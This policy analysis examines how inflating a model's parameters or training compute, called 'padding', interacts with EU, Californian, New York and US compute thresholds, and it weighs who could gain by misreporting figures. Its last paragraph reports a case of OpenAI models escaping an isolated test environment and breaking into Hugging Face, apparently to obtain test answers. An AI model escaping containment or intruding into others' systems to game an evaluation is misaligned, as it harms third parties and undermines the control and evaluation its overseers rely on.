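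The new experts are trainable because training is allowed to change them, but learning from prediction errors wouldn't change them because they never affect a prediction. The wording "adjusted through training" would therefore probably exclude them. However, many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, and depending on the software it could shrink the unused experts too. Someone could then plausibly claim that training had adjusted them.

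The active count excludes unused experts, but it also undercounts the other eight. Different tokens go to different experts, so over a long text the model uses all 84 billion of its original parameters. A law that counted only active parameters would treat the model as less than a third of its real size. Developers choose this design because it holds more knowledge for the same amount of arithmetic, so such a law would ignore the added capacity that makes the model good.

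Reusing a block, unlike padding, makes a model's parameter count understate its ability. A model that sends each token through the same one-billion-parameter block 24 times does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 24 separate blocks of that size. It can't do anything the ordinary model couldn't, since the ordinary model's blocks could all be identical. But it can process a token far more thoroughly than a model that uses the block once, so its ability should fall between those of the other two models.

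This design and the adapter should worry legislators most. A company that wants to stay below the House bill's one billion parameters gains nothing from adding frozen random layers, because they raise its count, but it might gain from reusing a block of 900 million parameters. Regulators might still be able to include such a model because the bill says "generally", though that wording offers only weak protection.

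### Trainable parameters can be padding too

Counting only parameters that training has really changed still would not keep padding out. If a linear layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a grid A, and a second grid B multiplies the result directly, the model computes

B(Ax) = (BA)x

and BA is itself a single grid. Whatever the pair can compute, one grid of the right size could have computed alone.

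The pair can still have many more parameters than the single grid. A grid that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has 16.8 million parameters. Suppose a developer replaces it with two grids, one that expands the 4,096 numbers to 40,960 and one that reduces them back to 4,096. Each has 168 million parameters, so the pair has 336 million, twenty times as many as before. All of them are active and trainable, and training does adjust them, so the padding can't be detected from any of the counts in the table.

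Ordinary models avoid this redundancy by putting a nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero, between two grids. Without that step, the extra parameters don't expand what the model can compute. They may change how training proceeds, so the padded model could end up slightly better or worse than the plain one. After training, the developer can remove the padding by multiplying the two grids together and releasing only the result.

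LoRA uses the same algebra for a legitimate purpose. Its grids A and B are also two linear layers with nothing between them, but the middle is narrow, so the pair has far fewer parameters than a single full grid. The width of the middle determines whether two grids pad the parameter count or reduce it, and a legal definition based on training alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Why the Commission moved to compute

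The Commission had a more ordinary reason for moving away from parameters, which was that a parameter threshold would have needed a second threshold for data. Recital 98 requires "a large amount of data" as well as a billion parameters, and the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, from April 2025, pointed out that the recital doesn't specify that amount. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a single compute threshold could cover both. In its final guidelines, the Commission added that providers can estimate training compute fairly easily, but conceded that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

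Two of the Commission's own examples show the effect of the change. A language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train by the rule of six. Another with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A threshold of one billion parameters would cover only the larger model, whereas the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers only the smaller one.

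The compute threshold may put these two models on the wrong sides. Kaplan's group also fitted a formula that predicts test loss from parameters and data together. With the constants that Wiegand and colleagues quote, it gives a loss of about 2.41 for the 600-million-parameter model and 2.10 for the 3.8-billion-parameter one, so the model below the threshold should be clearly better at predicting text. The formula is based on much smaller training runs and doesn't account for differences in data quality or design. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the Commission replaced a bad measure of ability with a good one. The new threshold does take data into account and is easier to apply.

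Turning "a billion parameters" into a number of operations also required a judgement about how much data is typical. The AI Office proposed 10^22 FLOP in April 2025, and by July the Commission had settled on 10^23. It explained that several of the earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which were a poor guide to the commercial models it wanted to cover. With the research models removed, the typical billion-parameter model used ten times as much compute. The eight examples in the final version have 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and still range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a ninefold spread.

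The Commission also had to decide which parameters to count, because its guidelines offer the rule of six as a way to estimate compute. The April draft used the parameters "active per forward pass", meaning those that process a token. The final version uses the total, but only for "some dense large language models", where dense means that every token passes through all the parameters. The formula therefore doesn't count unused experts, because a model that has them isn't dense. It does count frozen random layers, at the full rate of six operations per parameter per token, which is more than they take. For a model that reuses one block 24 times, the formula would give about a twenty-fourth of the true figure, so the provider would have to count the operations directly.

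## What counts as training compute

The main AI laws impose duties based on the number of operations used in training, so padding affects a model's legal status only if it raises that number. Frozen random parameters add operations, though fewer than trained ones, and how many they add depends on where they are in the model. Whether the extra operations count under the law depends on a few phrases that legislators and officials wrote with ordinary training in mind.

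### Six operations, four or two

Training handles each token in two passes. In the forward pass, a layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by its grid of parameters W, and produces a new list y:

y_i = Σ_j W_ij × x_j

For each parameter, the computer does one multiplication and adds the result to a sum. That makes two operations.

In the backward pass, the program works out how much the loss would change if each number in y changed slightly. Call these values the error signal, e. Earlier layers need an error signal of their own, so the program passes e back through the same parameters:

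error signal for x_j = Σ_i W_ij × e_i

This takes another multiplication and addition per parameter. The program must also calculate how the loss depends on the parameter itself. It multiplies e_i by x_j and adds the result to a running total for all the tokens in the current batch, which takes two more operations. At the end of the batch, it uses the total to adjust the parameter. A batch can hold millions of tokens, so the adjustment adds almost no computation per token.

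A trainable parameter therefore takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per token. A frozen parameter isn't adjusted, so the program can skip the last 2 operations, which leaves 4. If no trainable parameters come before the frozen one, the program can also skip passing the error signal back to earlier layers, which leaves only the 2 operations of the forward pass.

The models that Chatelain and colleagues built fall into the four-operation case because a trained layer came before every frozen one. A language model's embedding table comes before all its layers, and developers normally train it, so frozen layers in language models usually fall into this case. To get down to two operations, developers would have to freeze the table too, or give the random block a fixed table of its own.

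All these figures leave out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the rule of six with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule of six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

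### Carrying a model over the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The developer then adds 100 billion frozen random parameters in layers between the trained ones. At four operations per parameter per token, these add 6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.5 × 10^25, well over the threshold. If the 2021 result holds at this size, the model is no better than it was without them.

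The Commission's version of the rule of six, 6PD, uses the total parameter count P, so it gives 1.8 × 10^25 for the padded model. The table compares this case with two others. All the models train on 15 trillion tokens, and the last column assumes that the random layers neither help nor harm.

| Model | Operations performed | Shortcut, 6PD | Ordinary model of the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion trained parameters | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
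| The same, plus 100 billion frozen random ones between trained layers | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus 100 billion frozen random ones ahead of everything trainable | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| 50 billion trained parameters and 50 billion frozen random ones between trained layers | 7.5 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 |

The developer could cross the threshold with much less padding. The original model is 10^24 FLOP short, and about 17 billion frozen parameters between trained layers would make up the difference. If compute were estimated with the shortcut, 11 billion would be enough.

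In general, if a model has r frozen random parameters for every trained one, and they sit between trained layers, its count exceeds that of an equally good ordinary model by a factor of

1 + (2/3) × r

The shortcut gives a factor of 1 + r. To increase the true number of operations tenfold, a developer would need 13.5 frozen parameters for every trained one, and the computer would have to perform all the extra operations. Unused experts inflate a parameter count but add nothing to training compute, because no token passes through them.

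In the last row of the table, the developer freezes half of the original model at its random starting values instead of adding parameters. Compute falls by only a sixth, from 9 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while the model's quality falls to that of one with 50 billion parameters. Fully training a 50-billion-parameter model would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. So freezing random parameters is a bad way to get under a threshold, because a smaller model would be just as good and have a lower count. These quality comparisons extrapolate a long way from the small models of the 2021 experiment.

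Unlike frozen random parameters, frozen pretrained parameters took compute to train, so a law that counted only the latest training run would miss most of the compute behind an adapted model. The European and American texts avoid this by adding the compute from earlier training to the total, so padding in an original model still counts when somebody develops the model further.

### Two tests in the European guidelines

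The AI Act's threshold refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines this differently for each of the Commission's two thresholds. For the lower one, 10^23 FLOP, providers count the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For the systemic-risk threshold, they should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

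The Commission evidently assumed that any computation that helps update a model's parameters also makes the model more capable. That is reasonable for ordinary training but not for padding. Calculating how to adjust a trained layer requires passing the error signal back through any frozen layers after it, so those operations directly serve parameter updates. But the model would have been just as capable without the frozen layers, so it is hard to claim that the operations contributed to its capabilities.

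Recital 111 is ambiguous about whether compute used for padding counts. In the text on the European Commission's website, cumulative compute includes computation used across "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training and fine-tuning. If "intended" applies to the activity as a whole, every operation in pre-training counts, including padding, because pre-training is meant to enhance capabilities. If adding random layers is a separate "method", it counts only if the developer meant it to improve the model.

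Under the second reading, whether frozen layers count would oddly depend on why the developer added them. Chatelain's group hoped for a better model at a lower price, so their layers would count, but identical layers added to inflate the total would not. The Commission would need to establish the developer's intent, and a developer who wanted the layers to count could always say they were a failed experiment. I don't expect a regulator to rely on that distinction if it has an easier one.

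One of the Commission's own examples supports counting all training compute. A language model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The Commission counted all 10 trillion tokens and calculated 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while a single pass would have taken only about 10^21. The last few passes presumably taught the model very little, but the Commission counted them in full.

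The guidelines also let providers estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, and 50 percent utilisation. On those figures, the unpadded 100-billion-parameter model takes about 5.1 million chip-hours and the padded one 8.4 million. Erben and colleagues point out that this method can't separate one technique's operations from the rest. If the law excluded padding, a method the Commission expressly allows would overstate the padded model's compute.

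### Exclusions and the margin of error

The best argument for leaving padding out comes from the guidelines' list of compute that providers need not include. The list covers tests of a finished model, failed experiments whose results the developer throws away, and training a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns from. It also covers "recomputation of activations to save memory". Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the program needs again in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them.

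The Commission leaves recomputed operations out of the count, even though they contribute to parameter updates as directly as operations in a frozen layer do. It could treat padding the same way, since neither improves the model. The comparison is imperfect because recomputation repeats a calculation that is already in the count, whereas a random layer adds a new one.

Even if padding belonged on this list, a provider could probably still count it. The Commission says the listed items "need not be included", so providers may omit them but aren't forbidden to include them. This matters because padding is only useful to a provider that wants a higher compute figure.

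Providers may use any method if they document their assumptions and believe their estimate is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. For the padded model in the example, the shortcut gives 1.8 × 10^25, so the margin is 5.4 × 10^24. The true figure, 1.5 × 10^25, is only 3 × 10^24 lower, so the shortcut is acceptable. It stays within the margin as long as a model has no more than nine frozen parameters between its trained layers for every trained parameter. If the 100 billion random parameters come before all the trainable layers, the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25, and the shortcut overstates it by a third of the reported figure, slightly more than the margin allows.

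A provider that left out the padding would report 9 × 10^24 operations, and the margin would allow for a true figure of up to 1.17 × 10^25. The chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, so the provider would need a legal argument for the omission. With 45 billion frozen parameters instead of 100 billion, the omission would just fit within the margin, and the reported figure would be below the threshold while the true one was above it. But the margin is meant for honest uncertainty. A provider that knows about the extra operations can hardly call a figure that excludes them its best judgement, unless it believes that they don't count.

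The European Commission can amend the guidelines when experience or technology makes that necessary. In May 2026, its page for them still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would not by itself change which operations count as training compute.

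### The experts' answer

The study by Erben and colleagues deals with frozen parameters more directly. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published it as the opinion of outside experts, so it isn't binding. In its proposal, the law would presume that all computation directly contributing to parameter updates in the final model contributes to the model's capabilities. Developers could leave out only operations that don't directly contribute to those updates, so they couldn't exclude a frozen layer's computation just because the layer failed to improve the model.

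The experts list "partially-frozen model updates" among the operations to include in training compute, and they count four FLOP per token for each frozen parameter. They seem to have had useful frozen parameters in mind, since their example is a developer who keeps part of an existing language model fixed while teaching it to handle images. But the rule doesn't depend on whether the frozen values came from earlier training or from a random-number generator.

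For doubtful cases, they propose that a developer count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. A frozen random layer between trained layers meets the second condition, because its output changes whenever training changes the layers before it.

A random block placed before all the trainable parts of a model is harder to classify. Its output depends only on the text and on fixed numbers, so the developer could calculate it once, store it and use it to train any number of models. The experts would exclude work, such as preparing data, that a developer "could" do at any point without affecting the training, and the block might qualify for the same exclusion. They would also exclude operations whose outputs are never used to calculate updates, which should exclude a random block whose output the program multiplies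 by zero.

The study gives a formula for partly frozen models:

(2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D

For the padded example, the formula gives the right answer, 1.5 × 10^25, only if "active" means trainable. Elsewhere in the same study, active parameters are those a model uses to process a token, which include the frozen random ones. A developer using that meaning would count six operations for each frozen parameter and get 1.8 × 10^25. Any regulator who adopts the formula should replace "active" with "trainable".

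Another rule in the study could let small amounts of padding escape scrutiny. Developers would not have to track techniques in detail if together they used less than 20 percent of the training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. The 100 billion frozen parameters in the example would exceed that limit because they account for 40 percent of the operations, but the 17 billion that are just enough to reach the threshold account for only 10 percent.

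The experts and the Commission disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for use in training. The experts would generally exclude this compute because developers can reuse the data for other models, although they acknowledge that recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation. The Commission counts it toward the systemic-risk threshold when the data is not publicly accessible, even for samples that the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

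Counting the compute used to generate discarded samples makes sense when the selection improves the data. But it also lets a developer pad its training compute without adding parameters, by generating a huge number of samples, keeping a few and counting the compute for all of them. The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to make the selection, so it could object if the selection was a sham, though that might be hard to prove.

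### California and New York

California's wording is much less ambiguous. In AGORA's copy of the text, a foundation model is a frontier model if its developer "trained" it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition doesn't require that an operation improve the model, or that the developer intend it to. Operations in a frozen random layer are part of the computing power used in the training run, so they almost certainly count.

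The counting provision in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's almost exactly, including the phrase about material modifications. The act also uses California's definition of a model weight as a parameter "adjusted through training", which doesn't affect the compute count in either state. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

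The amendment made the operation count more important. New York's original act also covered models that a developer derived from a frontier model through knowledge distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers removed that provision and the $100 million cost test. The cost test would have done little to prevent padding, because extra operations also cost money.

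Neither state's definition includes a method of estimation, a margin of error or a list of exclusions, so the choice of method could decide whether a padded model exceeds the threshold. For example, training a model with 800 billion trained parameters and 400 billion frozen random ones between its trained layers on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The rule of six, applied to all the model's parameters, gives 1.08 × 10^26, which is above it. The statute refers to the computing power used in training, which favours the lower figure because the computer never performed the extra operations included in the higher one.

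California and New York count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the AI Act's threshold counts only floating-point operations. The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally whatever their floating-point precision, but its guidelines don't mention integers. A developer could build random layers from integers such as −1 and 1 and process them in integer arithmetic. Those operations would count in California and New York but perhaps not in the EU.

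### Whether the law counts padding

The second condition of the padding argument therefore mostly holds for compute. Frozen random layers between trained ones almost certainly count in California and New York. They very probably count toward the European Union's lower threshold, where the test is whether they contribute to parameter updates, and probably count toward the systemic-risk threshold too. The argument about capabilities is serious, but it would require the Commission to judge operations by their results, which it hasn't done in its own examples. The main exception, at least in Europe, is padding unconnected to the trained parts of the model.

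A developer could remove the remaining doubt by adding trainable parameters instead of frozen ones. Splitting a grid of parameters into two larger ones, with nothing between them, adds parameters that training updates and that take the full six operations each. Adding about 11 billion of these would bring the 100-billion-parameter model up to the European threshold.

Training the existing model for longer would be simpler still. At 6 × 10^11 operations per token, another 1.7 trillion tokens would bring its training compute above 10^25 FLOP. The developer could make the parameter updates so small that the model hardly changed. Every operation would still contribute directly to an update, and the finished model would be no larger or slower than before.

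## Who would gain from padding a model

A developer that wants to stay outside a law needs a lower count of training operations, and padding can only raise it. If a model takes C operations to train and padding adds p more, the total is C + p, which is never less than C. Padding therefore cannot bring an equally capable model from above a fixed threshold to below it. If the model was already below the threshold, padding only brings it closer or pushes it over.

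In the earlier example, padding raised a 100-billion-parameter model's training compute from 9 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which put it over the European Union's systemic-risk threshold. The developer used about 3.4 million extra hours on H100 chips and took on safety duties, but gained nothing in return.

To get under a threshold, a developer has to cut compute, which normally makes the model worse. Erben and colleagues call this "circumvention resistance" and give it as one of three reasons for basing regulation on training compute. Some methods achieve more with less compute, but padding does the opposite.

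### Contesting the classification

A European provider might still pad a model by accident, perhaps because it hoped, like Chatelain's group, that frozen layers would improve it with few extra resources. If the model's training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP, the provider can contest the classification, but it must send its arguments with the notice it owes the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so the notice may be due before there is a model to test.

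To show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, the provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises describing the model's design and training data. For a padded model, that description would be the best evidence, because it would show that half the parameters never changed. The standard for being among the most advanced also rises as the best models improve. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) put the number of public models above 10^26 FLOP at two as early as April 2025. A model no better than an ordinary one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP should be well behind the frontier by now.

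The procedure still favours the Commission. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, an excess that padding makes look larger. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and continue while the Commission decides. An open-source developer also loses its exemption from some documentation duties, because the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but it can reverse the decision if the facts change.

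### Modifying somebody else's model

A higher count can help someone when the law measures other models against it, as the Commission's one-third rule does. Under that rule, a company that modifies a model can do more training before becoming a provider itself if the original model has a higher count.

Suppose a modification takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 44 percent of the unpadded original's compute, so the modifier becomes a provider. Padding the original lowers the share to 27 percent, which keeps the modifier from becoming a provider.

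Training the unpadded original and modifying it took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so the modifier would probably become the provider of a model with systemic risk. If the original is padded, its own developer has the systemic-risk duties instead of the modifier.

However, the comparison assumes that the modification takes the same compute with or without padding. Training the unpadded model takes 6 × 10^11 operations per token, so 4 × 10^24 FLOP covers about 6.7 trillion tokens. The padded model takes 10^12 operations per token, so training it on the same text takes 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 44 percent of 1.5 × 10^25, the same percentage as for the unpadded model.

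Padding raises the compute per token by the same proportion in both training runs, so it cancels out. The one-third rule therefore limits a modifier that trains the whole model in the ordinary way to a third as many tokens as the original developer used, or 5 trillion in this case. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly so that the rule would treat large and small models equally.

A modifier gains only if somebody removes the padding before the modification starts. Frozen random layers between trained ones are hard to remove, since the trained layers have probably adapted to their output. The redundant pairs of grids described earlier are much easier to remove, because the developer can merge each pair before release. Suppose the developer adds 67 billion redundant trainable parameters this way. Training takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the released model has only 100 billion parameters.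 The modifier can then train it on 6.7 trillion tokens for 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 27 percent of the compute used to train the original.

Padding can work, but the original developer buys the extra compute and takes on systemic-risk duties, while the modifier gets the benefit. A company can't pad its own model to give itself a larger allowance, because the rule applies only to modifiers that are separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. Two companies could agree to share the cost, though the Commission might then ask which of them controls the model's parameters.

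Padding also takes a lot of compute for what it gains. The original developer must add three operations of padding for every extra operation the modifier may use. Raising the allowance from 3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP therefore takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP of padding, three quarters as much compute as the whole modification. The modifier could instead stop at 5 trillion tokens, or freeze the original parameters and train a small adapter, which takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. Training the adapter on all 6.7 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30 percent of the unpadded original's compute, though an adapter may learn less from the same text.

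Padding becomes more worthwhile if many companies modify the same padded model, since each gets the larger allowance. But when the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to reach one third. The fraction is also only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still treat a company as a provider at 27 percent.

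Padding on paper is far cheaper. The original developer could report 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that took 9 × 10^24. The true figure is within 30 percent of the reported one, the margin of error the guidelines allow, and the modification would then be 31 percent of the reported compute. But the report would be dishonest, and the developer would be declaring its own model above the systemic-risk threshold. Developers of smaller models don't face that second deterrent. One that reported 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 10^24 would stay far below the threshold and raise every modifier's allowance by 40 percent. The duties a modifier would avoid in this case are fairly modest, because they would cover only the modification: documenting the changes, having a copyright policy and summarising the new training data.

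A modifier could also benefit if the original developer keeps its compute secret. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate that compute, the guidelines replace the usual limit with a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. Padding that pushed a secretive developer's model over the systemic-risk threshold could therefore raise the modifier's limit a hundredfold, although the modification in the example would still exceed it.

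### When the largest model sets the line

A regulator could also tie its threshold to the largest training run so far. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of the largest known run. Kumar and Manning call this kind of threshold "frontier-connected" and describe a version in which the regulator compares new models with the largest one existing at the start of each three-month period.

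A threshold set relative to the largest model appeals to regulators because it adjusts automatically and keeps their workload steady, whereas a fixed threshold covers more and more models unless somebody raises it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will pass 10^26. They expect only 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, although their 90 percent ranges for individual years run from 6 to 35.

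The weakness of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run is that one model can change the threshold for everyone. Suppose the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If the developer had doubled the compute with padding, the largest run would be 10^27 FLOP and the threshold 10^26. Every model between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would then escape regulation without having changed at all.

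The developer's largest model would still be at ten times the threshold, so the developer would benefit only through its smaller models. To exempt one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to increase the compute used in its largest training run to 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The extra 3 × 10^26 FLOP is nearly four times what the smaller model took to train, and would require about 170 million hours on H100 chips. Competitors would get the same exemption without using any extra compute.

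The benefit would probably also be short-lived. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, unpadded training runs would catch up with a run whose compute had been doubled by padding in about six months.

Announcing an exaggerated figure would avoid the cost of computing. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could disclose information strategically to influence such a threshold. A laboratory might overstate its largest run to raise the threshold, or hide that run to keep the threshold low and smaller competitors regulated. The researchers suggest, among other measures, following the overall trend among frontier models so that any single figure matters less.

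None of the thresholds in force, or due to take effect in January 2027, depends on the largest run. The European Union's fixed threshold might be open to a weaker form of the same pressure. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the lower figure would cover too many models. Padded models would add to that number. But a developer that padded a model to encourage such an increase would take on the duties immediately, in the hope that the Commission would later remove them.

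### The American export rule

The United States briefly had a rule with a moving threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required companies to get a licence before exporting the parameters of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers had not published the parameters. It set a minimum of 10^26 operations. Published models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would have a reason to divert a weaker model when a better one was freely available.

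A commentary in the National Law Review said this allowed the scale to "float upwards" as developers published better models. If the threshold had followed the largest published model, anyone with enough chips could have raised it by publishing a heavily padded one. Developers of closed models would have had a strong reason to encourage this, since a higher threshold could have freed them from licensing.

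The bureau's wording prevented developers from raising the threshold by padding a published model. The threshold was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by widely used benchmarks and assuming the most efficient published methods. If a developer padded a published model from 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations, its benchmark scores would stay the same, and an efficient developer could match them with at most 2 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would not move. An honest overestimate could have lasted, however, because under the rule the threshold should not fall as training methods improved.

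The rule used the same number to limit further training of published models. A company could train one further without a licence if the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations needed to train the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. Because the official text refers to the operations *needed*, padding would not have changed the limit. The National Law Review commentary instead described it as 25 percent of the operations "used", and under that reading padding would have raised the limit.

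A separate provision did depend on how much compute a developer had used. As reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), it applied to companies that the US government had approved to run data centres with advanced American chips. Outside the United States and a list of close allies, these companies could fine-tune a controlled model only if they used no more than 25 percent of the operations in its original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25. Padding the model to 3 × 10^26 operations would have raised the limit to 7.5 × 10^25.

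Under this rule, unlike the European one, the company that paid for the padding could have benefited from it. A cloud company that also developed models could have padded a model at home and then done more fine-tuning abroad. As in the European case, it would have had to remove the padding before fine-tuning, or the extra compute per token would have cancelled the benefit. The rule is no longer in force, so nobody can use this method now.

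### Rewards for size

Padding would make much more sense if a government rewarded developers for building large models. Suppose it offered free computing time to any domestic developer whose model had at least 100 billion parameters. A developer with a 60-billion-parameter model could qualify by adding 40 billion parameters in experts that the model never used, and it would receive the whole benefit. The added parameters would require no extra training compute, and at two bytes each they would take up about 80 gigabytes of storage, a trivial cost for such a company.

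A minimum amount of training compute would be harder to exploit. If the programme required 10^24 FLOP, a developer that had used 6 × 10^23 would need another 4 × 10^23, or about 225,000 hours on H100 chips. That would still be worthwhile if the programme awarded a million chip-hours. But if the developer had suitable data, it would do better to spend the extra compute on useful training, because it would still qualify and would also get a better model.

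The laws and guidelines discussed so far offer no such reward. The most likely places to find one are subsidies, public computing grants, procurement rules and national-model contests. Establishing whether any of these sets a minimum model size would take a separate survey.

### What the gains cost

The table compares what a developer would pay to actually run the padding computation with what it could achieve by misreporting. For the rules on modification and fine-tuning, the price is calculated assuming that someone removes the padding before the later training.

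| Rule | Padding needed per extra operation allowed | Who pays and who gains | Could a false figure do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Padding never helps | The developer pays and nobody gains | An overstated figure only adds duties |
| EU one-third rule | 3 operations | The original developer pays; a separate modifier gains | Yes |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest run (proposal) | 10 operations | The largest developer pays; everyone near the line gains | Yes, if the regulator relies on announcements |
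| US licensing line for closed models (no longer in force) | Padding had no effect | Nobody gained | Only if it misled officials about capability or efficient training |
| US limit on fine-tuning abroad (no longer in force) | 4 operations | One company could both pay and gain | Yes |
| Reward for a minimum size (hypothetical) | 1 operation for a compute minimum; none for a parameter minimum | The same developer pays and gains | Yes |

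Under laws now in force, somebody benefits from the higher count, the third condition, only in a narrow case. The one-third rule can reward padding if the original developer removes the padding before release, or if it exists only in the reported figure. Padding does not help a developer escape the fixed thresholds in Europe and the American states.

The fourth condition, that the benefit exceeds the cost, mostly fails when a developer actually computes the padding. In the example for the one-third rule, the cheapest sufficient padding would take about 1.7 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $1.7 million for each dollar of the hourly rental price. A modifier might pay that to avoid systemic-risk duties, but it would also have to compensate the original developer for taking on those duties, and it could avoid them more cheaply by training on less text. The benefit could exceed the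 cost if many modifiers shared one padded model or if a government offered a large reward for size.

All these examples of padding are hypothetical. Erben and colleagues also describe strategic disclosure as something laboratories might do, without giving an example. Misreporting is a more plausible danger than real padding because a false figure takes almost no effort to produce. The main limit on misreporting is the chance that a regulator will notice.

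## How compute counts misjudge capability without any padding

Padding makes a weak model look large. The opposite error matters more for safety, because a strong model with a low compute count can escape duties that legislators wrote for strong models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

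A report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), gives McCandlish's reasons for disclosing information about training compute, which laboratories normally keep secret. He said that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that this affected both forecasts of AI progress and regulation. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

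A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a "frontier model" under California's law, however capable it is. EU law would still presume that it poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

### What the disclosure leaves open

Anthropic gave no figure for any single model, so nobody outside the company can tell how far below the line its models are. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and one commenter on the forum LessWrong noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), who started that discussion in *backslashN's Shortform*, reported McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes training after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning. The low counts therefore don't come from leaving out the later stages.

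In February 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog. The company added that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been much bigger without reaching the 10^26 threshold, since a model could use several times as much compute as Sonnet 3.7 and still fall below it.

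McCandlish's example of harm from the 10^26 line is less convincing. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to McCandlish, California's rules didn't cover this incident because they relied on the compute line alone.

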